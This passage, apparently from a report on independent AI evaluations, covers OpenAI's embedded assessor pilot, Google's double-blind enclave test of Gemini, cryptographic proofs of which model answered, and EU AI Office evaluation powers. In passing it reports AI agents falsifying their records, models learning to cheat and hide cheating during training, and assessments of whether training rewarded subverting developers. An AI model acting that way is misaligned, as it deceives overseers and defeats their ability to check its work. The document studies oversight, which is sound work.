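| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs, by studying models' internals | Internal signals, which Goodfire analyses on its own platform |
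| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, raw written reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts and safety case documents |

Apollo planned to send six people for four months and to publish two reports, one on training and one on the other three claims. If all six worked full-time, they would do about 100 person-weeks of work, nearly four times METR's effort on its November assessment of Anthropic. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December, and Transluce intends to return in early 2027 for a fuller assessment.

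METR's subject is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives. OpenAI and METR have also tentatively agreed on a further test of OpenAI's monitoring systems. Goodfire's work gives outsiders a rare look at a closed model's internals. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, but Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may be very useful to OpenAI, but it gives the public less of an independent verdict.

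In their September paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues recommended covering at least internal monitoring, alignment, and the security controls and permissions that apply to AI agents. None of the four assignments is mainly about these controls and permissions, although the Hugging Face attack began with agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. Charnock and colleagues also wanted continuous assessments, with detailed reports at least every quarter, but the pilot is only six weeks long.

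### OpenAI's six protocols

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* groups the working rules under six headings. Apollo and Transluce have published many of the terms they work under, and these show how much each rule helps.

On scoping and iteration, an assessor can adjust its work as it learns more, which makes it less dependent on the developer's first selection of evidence. That selection badly misled the investigators in August. METR can set its own priorities and repeat its searches, but only within the agreed training run. Transluce can request more access during its six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant each request. Choosing the largest run was at least a simple rule that left OpenAI little room to pick a well-behaved example, although the largest run may not be the most dangerous.

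The secure on-site environment lets OpenAI show assessors material it would be reluctant to send out, such as source code and unreleased models. When a model's answers raise a question, assessors can examine the records behind those answers. An assessor with checkpoints and source code can also better check which model is running than one who only sends requests. In return, the assessor works almost entirely on OpenAI's equipment. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI provides the devices and workspace and pays for the computing. Transluce accepts no payment and can use some of its own tools, but only on the models OpenAI makes available.

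Transluce takes disputes first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go directly to the committee. An engineer or manager who wants to withhold a file can therefore be overruled. The committee, which has authority over OpenAI, will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings, including material the public cannot see. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, and if it sides against an assessor, no outside body can order OpenAI to comply.

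NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an OpenAI employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

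This system gives staff the clearer rules that the dismissed researchers had asked for, and it makes the company answerable for a published statement instead of the employee who mentioned it informally. It also prevents one employee's misunderstanding from becoming a public finding. But an employee who isn't on the list has no confidential way to reach Apollo. If such an employee tried to tell Apollo about a problem in a training run it wasn't examining, OpenAI would learn of the attempt before Apollo heard the details, and Apollo would have no records to confirm the story. Apollo could publish only if OpenAI attested to the problem.

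Conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods deal with the assessor's own ties. A cooling-off period is a minimum gap before someone moves between an assessor and the company it assesses, so that the prospect of a job doesn't influence a report. Balesni, for example, helped found Apollo in 2023 and later worked on alignment tests at OpenAI. A rule about individual jobs would not cover the sale of a whole organisation. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. Refusing that much money is decent evidence of independence in fact, but a possible buyer is still an awkward client. Apollo has already worked with OpenAI to test training methods meant to prevent scheming, so if it now judges whether training rewarded subversion, it may be reviewing methods it helped to develop.

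OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's embedded staff and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company needs to know who is using its internal systems, but it could also use this power to reject a critic. Readers could judge whether a rejection was justified only if Transluce published it with the reasons.

The last heading covers publication and responsible disclosure, a term from computer security for giving the owner of a flawed system time to fix it before the flaw becomes public. Apollo's terms let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, so the terms protect those conclusions better than the evidence behind them.

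Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one. If it found that OpenAI's tests worked on released models but failed on a stronger internal one, it could publish only the first finding. Transluce can say that a restriction affected its conclusions, but readers would not know how.

Delays matter because OpenAI replaces its models quickly. It went from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra in less than five months, with GPT-5.6 in between. By the end of a four-month assessment, OpenAI will probably have replaced the model that was newest at the start, and publication may add a further delay. A late report on how OpenAI trains and monitors its models would stay useful for longer, since those practices may change less from one model to the next.

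### The promise of "employee-like" access

Altman had promised independent evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, but Transluce said its own access was not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed really able to talk to employees. She also said that none of them could read Slack, the messaging system OpenAI's staff use to discuss their work.

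Slack messages matter more after the dismissals because they would partly make up for cautious interviews. Staff write most of them only for each other. The messages also contain personal matters, legal advice and plans unrelated to safety, so OpenAI has reasonable grounds for withholding some of them. A search limited to channels about training and monitoring would avoid much of this material.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors and share what it learns. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

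OpenAI had proposals to work from, although the field has no settled standard. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, appeared six days after Altman's promise. It called for evaluators with full editorial control and no other significant commercial business with the developer, and for openness about the nature of their access. The pilot meets some of these conditions, particularly on openness. The missing Slack access and the approved list were OpenAI's choices, not requirements of any standard.

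Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI plausibly met its commitments under the White House Accord but did not meet Altman's stronger promise, which OpenAI's announcement did not mention. He was still glad OpenAI ran the pilot, since nobody had forced it to. A staged approach would be reasonable if access grows, and Transluce's planned return in 2027 is a modest sign that it might.

### The dispute over Apollo's scope

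In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained in a public post that OpenAI was treating "the full scope" of Apollo's assignment as just "one part of one model's training." Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". In *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, Faisal (2026) also quotes Chen as saying he was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence a decision during talks, which were still going on as of 5 December.

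Apollo's assessment has two stages, and the first was always going to be about training. If by "initial" Chen meant that OpenAI was only starting with one part of one model, then OpenAI was being slow or cautious, and Apollo may have complained too early. Meinke's phrase "the full scope" implies that OpenAI considered the rest of the assignment closed, which would be much worse. A written scope with dates for the later stages would settle most of this disagreement, and either side could propose publishing one.

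Even on the more charitable reading, the access offered was less than OpenAI had announced. For the first stage alone, OpenAI had listed several models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and the behaviour those systems had flagged. Nightingale wrote in a memo that the access fell short of the announcement and was not enough to assess Apollo's four claims. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had said before the dispute that the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

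### What part of a training run can prove

A narrow scope mainly weakens reassuring results, as does doubt about which model is running. Evidence that one part of training rewarded subversion would disprove the claim about training, but assessors would learn very little about the rest of training from finding no such evidence in that part.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model's training rewarded subversion, and that any such reward is in one of ten parts of the training, each equally likely. An assessor examines randomly chosen parts and finds any problem in them. If they examine one part and find nothing, the chance that there is a problem somewhere is (0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8), or 18.4%. The same calculation gives the other rows.

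| Parts examined, out of ten | Chance that training rewarded subversion, after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18.4% |
| 5 | 11.1% |
| 9 | 2.4% |
| 10 | 0% |

Six people working for four months can't improve the figures in the top row of the table, because the calculation already assumes that they make no mistakes. They might learn more from spending a weekend on the other nine parts. The figures also assume that OpenAI chose the part at random. A clean result would mean more than the table suggests if OpenAI chose the part it was most worried about, and less if it chose the part it had checked most carefully.

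Real training is harder to divide than this, because its parts affect each other. A model might learn to cheat in one stage and to hide the cheating in a later one. In OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack, the important sign was that complex cheating increased during a training run. An assessor who saw only one stretch of that run could have measured the cheating there without learning that it was rising.

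An assessor confined to training records could not assess the claim about internal use, because those records contain no direct evidence of what a model did later on the company's systems. Apollo would face the same limit even with excellent staff, plenty of time and complete editorial freedom. EconoTimes reports Nightingale's warning that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result.

### The right to describe the limits

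OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls these permissions "meta-transparency" rights and describes them as an essential part of the pilot. Its reports will include the questions it could not assess.

Without this right, Apollo might have had to choose between publishing a misleadingly reassuring report and leaving without explaining why. With it, readers can tell whether Apollo examined internal use and found no subversion or was unable to examine it. OpenAI also has a reason to grant access, because a refusal may be published.

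Transluce's version is more precise because it will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. A list of refused requests is harder to dismiss as a complaint about tone, and other assessors can compare it with their own. The list would also show whether OpenAI tended to refuse requests about the same subject.

The right does not give Apollo the missing evidence. If OpenAI limits Apollo to one part of one model's training, Apollo would honestly have to report that it had been unable to test most of what it came to test. Readers would know not to take reassurance from the pilot, but would learn nothing about whether OpenAI's models try to subvert their developers. OpenAI could also decide not to invite back an assessor who complains in public. Apollo took that risk in December, before it had a report to publish, while OpenAI could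 still change the scope.

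## Google's sealed evaluation of a Gemini model

OpenAI's assessors work on OpenAI's equipment and have to negotiate what they may see. Google has tried to use hardware to replace some of the trust that such an arrangement requires. In the summer of 2026, the auditing institute AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on Google's cloud inside an enclave, a sealed part of a computer. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own test the same way. Google could not see the questions or answers, and the evaluators could not see the model's weights.

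Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced the tests for Google on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. Flash-Lite, the small, cheap Gemini model tested, had already been on general sale for a year, so no release depended on the outcome. Google published the method but no safety score.

### Why the questions need protecting

An evaluator who tests a model over the developer's API shows the developer every question. If the questions later get into training data, even by accident, the next model may score well because it has seen the test. *Double Blind Evals*, the participants' joint technical report (Trask, Messing et al., 2026), cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. Developers can promise not to keep the questions, but the evaluator has no way to check. A developer could instead give the evaluator the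 weights, but Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received readable frontier weights to keep a benchmark secret.

AVERI's questions came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. They covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's institute wrote its own private set about harmful content in a Singaporean context. Either set would have lost much of its value after one use over an API. An evaluator whose questions stay secret can reuse them on the next model and compare the two models.

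### How an enclave proves what it is running

An enclave offers two protections against the company that operates the computer. The first is privacy. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so anyone who copied the memory would get only scrambled data. The encryption key is temporary. The chip creates it when the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops.

The second is evidence of which software is running. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign records that nobody else can forge. As the enclave starts, each layer of software computes a fingerprint of the next layer before starting it. The chip then signs the full list of fingerprints, and the signed list is called a hardware attestation. A remote user compares the list with the fingerprints of the software they expect. The user also supplies a random number that must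 appear in the signed record, so the operator can't reuse a record from an earlier, honest session. The record also contains an encryption key, which ensures that the user's data goes only to that enclave.

A fingerprint is useful only if the user knows what software it belongs to. Ideally, the source code is public and anyone can build the software from it and get the same fingerprint. Otherwise, the user learns that some fixed program is running, but not what it does.

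Chip makers designed enclaves to protect one customer from a cloud company, but a blind evaluation has two customers who also need protection from each other. Trask and colleagues explain the solution with an old puzzle about two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short public program that takes two numbers, outputs which is larger and deletes both. Each millionaire checks that the enclave is running that program before sending in their balance.

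### The procedure

Google and the evaluators could not simply agree on a short public program, because each side had code to protect as well as data. They used PySyft, software from the nonprofit OpenMined, to manage the exchange. It works in seven steps:

1. The developer collects the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator collects the questions and any code for analysing the answers.
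2. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. That side can switch it off but gets no other privileges.
3. Each side asks the enclave for its signed record and checks the software.
4. If the two sets of code have to fit together closely, each side can upload a dummy model or dummy questions for the other to practise on.
5. Each side sends its real code and files into the enclave over an encrypted connection.
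6. Each side reviews the other's code, with the secret parts blacked out, and approves or rejects it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and releases the result to whoever they agreed should receive it.

In AVERI's test, only AVERI could decrypt the answers, and its staff graded them. According to MINT Research, AVERI then gave Google a confidential report containing written findings and some small-scale figures. AVERI took no payment.

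The evaluator can approve code with parts blacked out without learning how the model works. The main risk is that the code might send the questions out of the enclave. A language model mostly multiplies and adds large tables of numbers, using functions from public libraries such as PyTorch. The developer's secret is how it combines them. A tool called syft-restrict therefore checks that the hidden lines use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can open a network connection. The same method lets an evaluator hide its grading code from the developer.

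This check protects the questions, but it does not rule out that the hidden code manipulates the model's answers. The code could use a few permitted calculations to recognise a question about explosives and push the model towards refusing it. It also matters who receives the output, because the code could hide the questions in it. Only AVERI could decrypt the answers, which avoided that risk.

### What it cost

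The test ran on a single NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip, with 80 gigabytes of memory. The host computer's Intel processor encrypted the main memory. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at less than 5%, which would add less than half an hour to a ten-hour test. They took that figure from measurements NVIDIA published in 2023 and do not report a measurement from the pilot.

Legal agreements and code review took far more effort than the computing, though Trask and colleagues don't give the hours or costs. Later tests could reuse the agreements, but a developer that changes its code has to submit it for review again, which would be a serious problem just before a launch.

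Model size is the other obstacle. At one byte per weight, the larger DeepSeek V4's weights alone would fill the memory of twenty H100s. To test a model that large, the participants would have to link many enclaves through encrypted connections, which Trask and colleagues call the next milestone. The pilot also used only questions and answers. A hacking test in which an agent works for hours would need its whole simulated network inside the sealed system, because the enclave has to block outside connections.

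### Where AVERI had to trust Google

The pilot fell short of its design in three ways, one of which was that "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted". Gemini relies on some of Google's proprietary code, and rewriting the model to use only public components was too large a job. The assurance that hidden code could not leak the questions therefore covered only part of the code. Google told AVERI about this limitation, and AVERI accepted it.

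The enclave's operating system was the second weakness. Google publishes its source code and expected fingerprints, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build includes private signing keys, so nobody outside Google can rebuild the system and confirm that the fingerprint matches the source.

Finally, Google's services signed and checked the attestation. An enclave normally protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't conspire against them. Here the cloud company was also the developer under examination, so AVERI relied on Google for part of the proof that Google could not see the questions.

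The protection was still much better than an API would have given. With an API, one forgotten log file could put the questions into a training set. Getting them out of the enclave would probably have required Google to tamper with a security product it sells to other customers. The pilot therefore protected well against accidents, which are the more likely way for questions to leak, but less well against a determined developer. Google also had physical control of the machine, and NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from its H100 protection, according to noze's company blog post *Cryptographic proofs over inference*. Renting the enclave from a competing cloud company would reduce these risks, but Google would then have to send its weights to that company.

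Half of the joint report's thirty authors list Google as an affiliation, and the rest come from organisations that took part. They deserve credit for publishing the weaknesses, but they seem too optimistic in speculating that if a model tampered with its own test, the fingerprint would stop matching and the enclave would halt at once. Such an alarm would have helped OpenAI when its agents falsified their records. But the fingerprints they describe are of software as it loads. To guard against later changes, the enclave would have to keep measuring itself during the test or prevent the model from altering the software.

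### Tying the test to the product

Even a perfect enclave shows only what ran inside it. A developer could give the evaluator a better-behaved model than the one it sells to customers, and the attestation would still be accurate. Trask and colleagues do not report publishing a fingerprint of the Gemini weights, so the public must rely on Google's word that the model in the enclave was the Flash-Lite that customers use. AVERI could have tested this statistically by comparing the sealed model's answers with the public product's on questions AVERI didn't mind revealing.

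Published fingerprints of the weights would help readers check whether AVERI tested the model Google serves. The enclave would compute a fingerprint of the tested weights, and AVERI would publish it with its findings. Google would separately publish the fingerprint of the weights behind its product. If the two match, Google has publicly committed itself to serving the file AVERI tested, and if they differ, readers know that AVERI's findings are about a different file.

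Suppose Google publishes the fingerprint 7e2a but later switches to a compressed copy to save money. The compressed copy has a different fingerprint, so Google's statement becomes false. Customers would not notice, but an employee or a regulator with access to the servers could prove the switch. If the product's servers also ran in enclaves and attached a signed fingerprint to each answer, the customer's software could detect it.

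Changing one weight out of billions produces a completely different fingerprint, so a mismatch doesn't show whether the change matters. The fingerprint also covers only the weights, so other parts of the system can differ even when it matches. When OpenAI gave AISI a wrongly configured version of GPT-5.5, the fault was in the safeguards, and the weights could still have matched.

The earlier example of 1,000 models assumed a 30% chance that the developer served an unfaithful configuration, which left a 7.8% chance of danger after a clean result. Suppose that 20 of those 30 percentage points come from wrong weights and 10 from wrong safeguards. A matching fingerprint rules out the wrong weights, leaving a 10 in 80, or 12.5%, chance of an unfaithful configuration. Of the 200 dangerous models, 175 would then be served faithfully and 25 unfaithfully. With 10% of the first group and 90% of the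 second passing, 40 dangerous models would pass along with the 800 safe ones, so the chance of danger after a clean result would fall to 40 ÷ 840, or 4.8%. Confirming the safeguards as well would lower it to 2.4%.

Some commercial services already cover more than the weights. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model in an enclave and publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's request). An evaluator could test that exact combination, and a customer could later check that the service is running it. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a research meeting, notes that proof of which model is running would also help developers detect tampering by insiders.

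### Two earlier prototypes

OpenMined first tried a double-blind evaluation in 2024 with Anthropic and AISI. They used GPT-2, an old model, and five rows of a biology dataset. Both the model and the questions were public, so no secrets were at risk. According to MINT Research, the secure computation took just over a minute. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the trial was useful for finding missing security features but did not achieve its main goal of getting two organisations to trust the system with real secrets.

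*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets customers check that the model they are using is the one that was tested. An enclave runs the auditor's questions on the model and publishes the score in a public log, together with fingerprints of the weights, the test code and the questions. When a customer later uses the model, another enclave checks that the weights match the log before it answers. The customer gets a signed record linking the model, its test score, the prompt and the reply. Schnabl and colleagues point out that this also catches honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version.

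The prototype ran on Amazon's cloud and used Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion weights, compressed to four bits each. Its enclaves could not use a graphics chip, so the model ran on ordinary processors.

| | Enclave on ordinary processors | Graphics chip, no enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Time for 100,000 tokens | About 15 hours | About 8 minutes |
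| Accuracy on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |

The enclave's price per token was about 48 times that of the graphics chip. Most of the difference came from using ordinary processors, which were almost 22 times as expensive even without an enclave. Adding the enclave roughly doubled that price. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version using graphics chips to cost as little as five times the normal price, but if NVIDIA's 5% figure holds up in practice, they were too pessimistic.

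The lower accuracy comes from the compression and from a shorter limit on how much text the model could handle. The difference matters because the system lets a developer have a compressed model audited and then deploy the full one, on the assumption that the audit is a good approximation. A gap of 7.5 percentage points on a knowledge test is a reason to doubt that the two models would always behave alike on a safety test.

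Schnabl and colleagues also suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers. Readers could then believe the result if they trusted any one manufacturer. But every enclave would hold the weights and the questions, so a flaw in one would expose both.

### Proof without a trusted chip

A cryptographic proof of inference is meant to remove the need to trust a chip maker. The developer publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that matches only one exact set of weights. It then provides a mathematical proof that those weights produced a given reply. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or repeating the computation.

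Checking a computation can be much easier than repeating it, as a simpler problem shows. Suppose a developer claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, gives *C*. The checker picks a random list of numbers *r*, multiplies *B* by *r*, multiplies *A* by the result, and compares this with *C* times *r*. For tables with *n* rows and columns, this takes roughly *n*² steps, while repeating the multiplication by the standard method takes *n*³. If *C* is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ, because the developer could not know *r* in advance. Proofs of inference apply the same principle of unpredictable checks to a whole model. The strongest are also zero-knowledge, meaning they reveal nothing about the weights.

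*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposed using such proofs to certify benchmark scores, so that a developer could run a test itself and prove that the score came from the committed model. The difficulty has been the amount of computation required. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for Llama 4 Maverick, an open Meta model with 400 billion weights, took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens.

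Anthropic released FlashProve, a much faster prototype, in November 2026. On one H100 it proves about 110 tokens a second for the same model, which still takes 70 to 95 times as much computing as running the model alone. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the commitment takes about 39 minutes to prepare and then covers roughly 16 million requests, and that each request's proof is about 19 megabytes and takes an ordinary computer 17 seconds to check. FlashProve is fast partly because Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its weights for any one token. Requests are limited to 1,024 tokens, which is far too short for most agent tasks.

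No company will use 70 times its normal computing on every reply, but an auditor could ask for proofs of a random sample. Suppose a provider secretly sends 1% of requests to a cheaper model. An auditor who picks 300 replies at random has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one from the cheaper model. Proving 300 full-length requests would take one H100 about 47 minutes. Before learning which replies the auditor wanted, the provider would have to save its replies in a form it couldn't alter.

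That calculation assumes that a proof always exposes the wrong model, which FlashProve does not yet guarantee. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper on a rival system, explains that FlashProve by default checks only one token, the one with the highest probability of coming next under the model. A cheaper model would often choose the same token. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. Commercial models also usually choose at random among several likely tokens, and FlashProve does not check whether the provider made that choice fairly.

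The arithmetic poses a deeper problem, because these proofs need whole numbers, while commercial systems use rounded decimals that can change slightly with the hardware and the number of users. FlashProve therefore proves the output of a whole-number version of the model. Solberg reports that this version's top-ranked token differs from that of the ordinary 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If differences occurred independently at the lower rate, fewer than one in 1,000 replies of 100 tokens would match throughout (0.932¹⁰⁰ = 0.09%). An honest provider would fail a strict check almost every time unless it served the whole-number version to its customers.

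Solberg's Sable checks entire replies, including the random choices, for models of about 32 billion weights. Proving a 4,096-token request takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing it and costs about six cents. Sable uses a whole-number version of the model, which has the same top choice as the original only 86.3% of the time. Each proof also reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model completely. Sable therefore suits open models but is of little use for closed ones such as Gemini or Claude.

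*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a method that aims to prove what providers actually serve, including their ordinary arithmetic and hidden instructions. The method spot-checks parts of the computation and allows for normal rounding. So far it is practical only for very small models. A proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds on a graphics chip. At the default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation and still pass. Song concedes that this could save the provider up to half the cost, but chose the settings to catch cheating that is more common, such as switching a whole reply to a cheaper model, which makes nearly all of the computation incorrect.

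| System | Largest model shown | Extra cost | Whom the examiner must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 trial | GPT-2, with five rows of test data | Just over a minute in total | The chip makers |
| Attestable Audits | 8 billion weights, compressed | About 48 times the price per token | Amazon, as the enclave's maker |
| Google's pilot | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on one chip | Under 5%, plus legal work and code review | Intel, NVIDIA and Google |
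| FlashProve | 400 billion weights, about 17 billion active | 70 to 95 times the computing | The mathematics and the checking software |
| Sable | About 32 billion weights | 41 to 50 times the computing time | The mathematics and the checking software |

Enclaves are the better choice for testing a closed model in the next year or two. They add little enough overhead to be used for every question, and they can run the developer's normal software. They also hide the evaluator's questions, whereas with FlashProve the provider has to read each request to answer it. Proofs are more promising for checking a product after release, when a small sample is enough and a customer has no reason to trust the provider's hardware. The checking software needs scrutiny too. Anthropic's team wrote computer-checked proofs of FlashProve's security, but Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the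 paper, those proofs and the running code all describe the same system.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. According to *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026), the company also proposes that regulators use them to make sure providers serve only approved models. But a proof covers only the replies for which someone demands one, so a company could prove every reply to its customers and still run an unapproved model on other servers for its own research. To rule that out, a regulator would need a complete list of the company's servers and the power to inspect them.

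## The European AI Office's power to examine models

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to order an AI company to open a model, and the servers that run it, to testing, and to fine a company that refuses. AISI, METR and OpenAI's four assessors have no comparable power. The Commission acts through its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, which can handle many different tasks. The power gives the Office a way to obtain access, but does much less to determine whose computers the tests run on or whether the Office has people who know how to test a frontier model.

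### From documents to the model itself

The powers come from the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). Under Article 91, the Commission can demand technical documents and other information from a provider, the Act's word for a company that puts a model on the market. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model, and Article 93 lets the Commission order the provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently refuses access or gives misleading answers up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

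The European Commission's *Article 92*, which gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, allows the AI Office to evaluate a model if documents are not enough to show whether the provider is complying. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, a danger serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, without starting with documents. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

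The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026). *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that the amendments postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028. The amendments did not change Article 92. Providers of general-purpose models have had obligations under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year.

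### What the Commission can order

The European Commission set out how evaluations work in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation took effect on 10 August, eight days after the power it governs.

The Commission can order access to an API, the source code, the weights, and the infrastructure that hosts the model, as well as the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it is answering. This access can extend to everything the provider's own employees can reach. Altman promised outside evaluators that level of access, but Transluce said it did not get it. The provider must also make sure that no technical or other constraint seriously impedes the evaluation.

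The rules are much less complete on the practical arrangements.

| Question | What the rules provide | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the test environment? | The Commission sets the means of access, tools, conditions and deadline, and can set a minimum speed and capacity | Whether the model runs on the provider's computers or the Commission's |
| Who pays? | No rule | Whether the provider can charge for computing |
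| Must the provider supply tools? | Yes, if the Commission specifies them as part of the access | Whether this covers the provider's own test software |
| Must the provider supply engineers? | No rule | Whether the Commission's experts can insist on an engineer's help |
| Must the provider switch off logging? | Only if the Commission requires it, and only as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality need | How the Commission would confirm that logging is off |
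| What makes an expert independent? | The Commission must consider a list of ties to AI providers | How strong a tie disqualifies someone |

The most important gap concerns where the Office would examine the model. "Access to model weights" could mean a copy on the Commission's own computers, or permission to study the weights on the provider's premises. With a copy, the Office would be nearly as free as the US center is with an open Chinese model, but it would need enough hardware to run the model and enough security to prevent its theft. Since access has to be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation, a provider could argue that a copy is excessive when an on-site inspection would be enough. The model will probably stay with the provider for at least the first few evaluations.

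The power to set a minimum capacity would have helped METR and Redwood, who had to ask OpenAI to raise their token limit. The Commission could write the limit it needs into its order. It is less clear who would pay for the computing. If a provider charged so much that the Commission had to cut its tests short, the charge would arguably be one of the constraints the regulation forbids, but nobody has tested that argument. The Commission can hire experts under the EU's general financial rules, which suggests it would pay their fees itself.

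The lack of a rule on engineers could cause more trouble. The duty to provide access falls on the people authorised to represent the company, who are unlikely to know what a field in a training log means. The Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with a provider about its internal tests and safeguards, but Article 92 places this before the request for access, and many important questions come up once testing has begun. The Office can then send written questions under Article 91. Lawyers will probably help draft the answers, and a wrong answer can lead to a fine, so the replies may be accurate but slow and narrow. The investigators at OpenAI, by contrast, learned a lot from nine researchers who explained things to them.

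According to 高, the Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, so employees can contact it without going through their employer. Apollo cannot offer a similar channel to OpenAI staff who are not on the approved list.

### Switching off the logs

The European Commission can require a provider to disable any logging that could track the Commission's access, to keep its questions private. If the Commission doesn't require this, the provider can leave its normal logging on.

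An expert without access to the hosting infrastructure would find it difficult to confirm that the provider has complied, because a server that keeps a copy of every question sends back the same answers as one that doesn't. With access, the expert could look for the logs but might miss some, since a large company's systems can copy data to many places. An enclave like the one Google used with AVERI would give better evidence, and the Commission's power to specify technical means seems broad enough to require one.

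Turning off all logging would also remove records that could show which checkpoint answered each request and which filters were running. The Office would want those records as evidence if it later suspected that it had tested the wrong configuration. A better order would require the provider to record the model version and settings for every request but discard the questions and answers.

### Who counts as an independent expert

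The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model. It can choose them through an open call, take them directly from the Act's scientific panel or hire them under the EU's financial rules. The Act requires them to be independent of every AI provider, not just the one whose model they are evaluating.

To judge whether an expert is independent, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares ownership, governance, management, staff or resources with a provider. It must also consider the expert's contracts with any provider during at least the previous 12 months, and any earlier appointments by the Commission. Experts must declare their interests and stay independent throughout the appointment. The regulation does not automatically disqualify an expert for any of these ties. A strict ban on contracts with AI companies would exclude most of the organisations that know how to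 test frontier models, so some discretion is sensible. However, outsiders will find it hard to predict or check how the Commission uses that discretion.

A provider can object to an expert, but the Commission may end an appointment on that basis only if the objection proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert fails the Act's criteria. This makes it hard for a company to remove a critic. OpenAI has far more control over Transluce, because each member of the embedded team needs OpenAI's approval.

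When a company under investigation hires outside lawyers or technical advisers to read the Commission's confidential file, the regulation requires them to report any job they take with that company or its competitors for three years after the investigation ends. It has no equivalent rule for the experts who evaluated the model. An expert could join the company soon after evaluating its model, and the prospect of that job could affect the expert's judgement during the evaluation.

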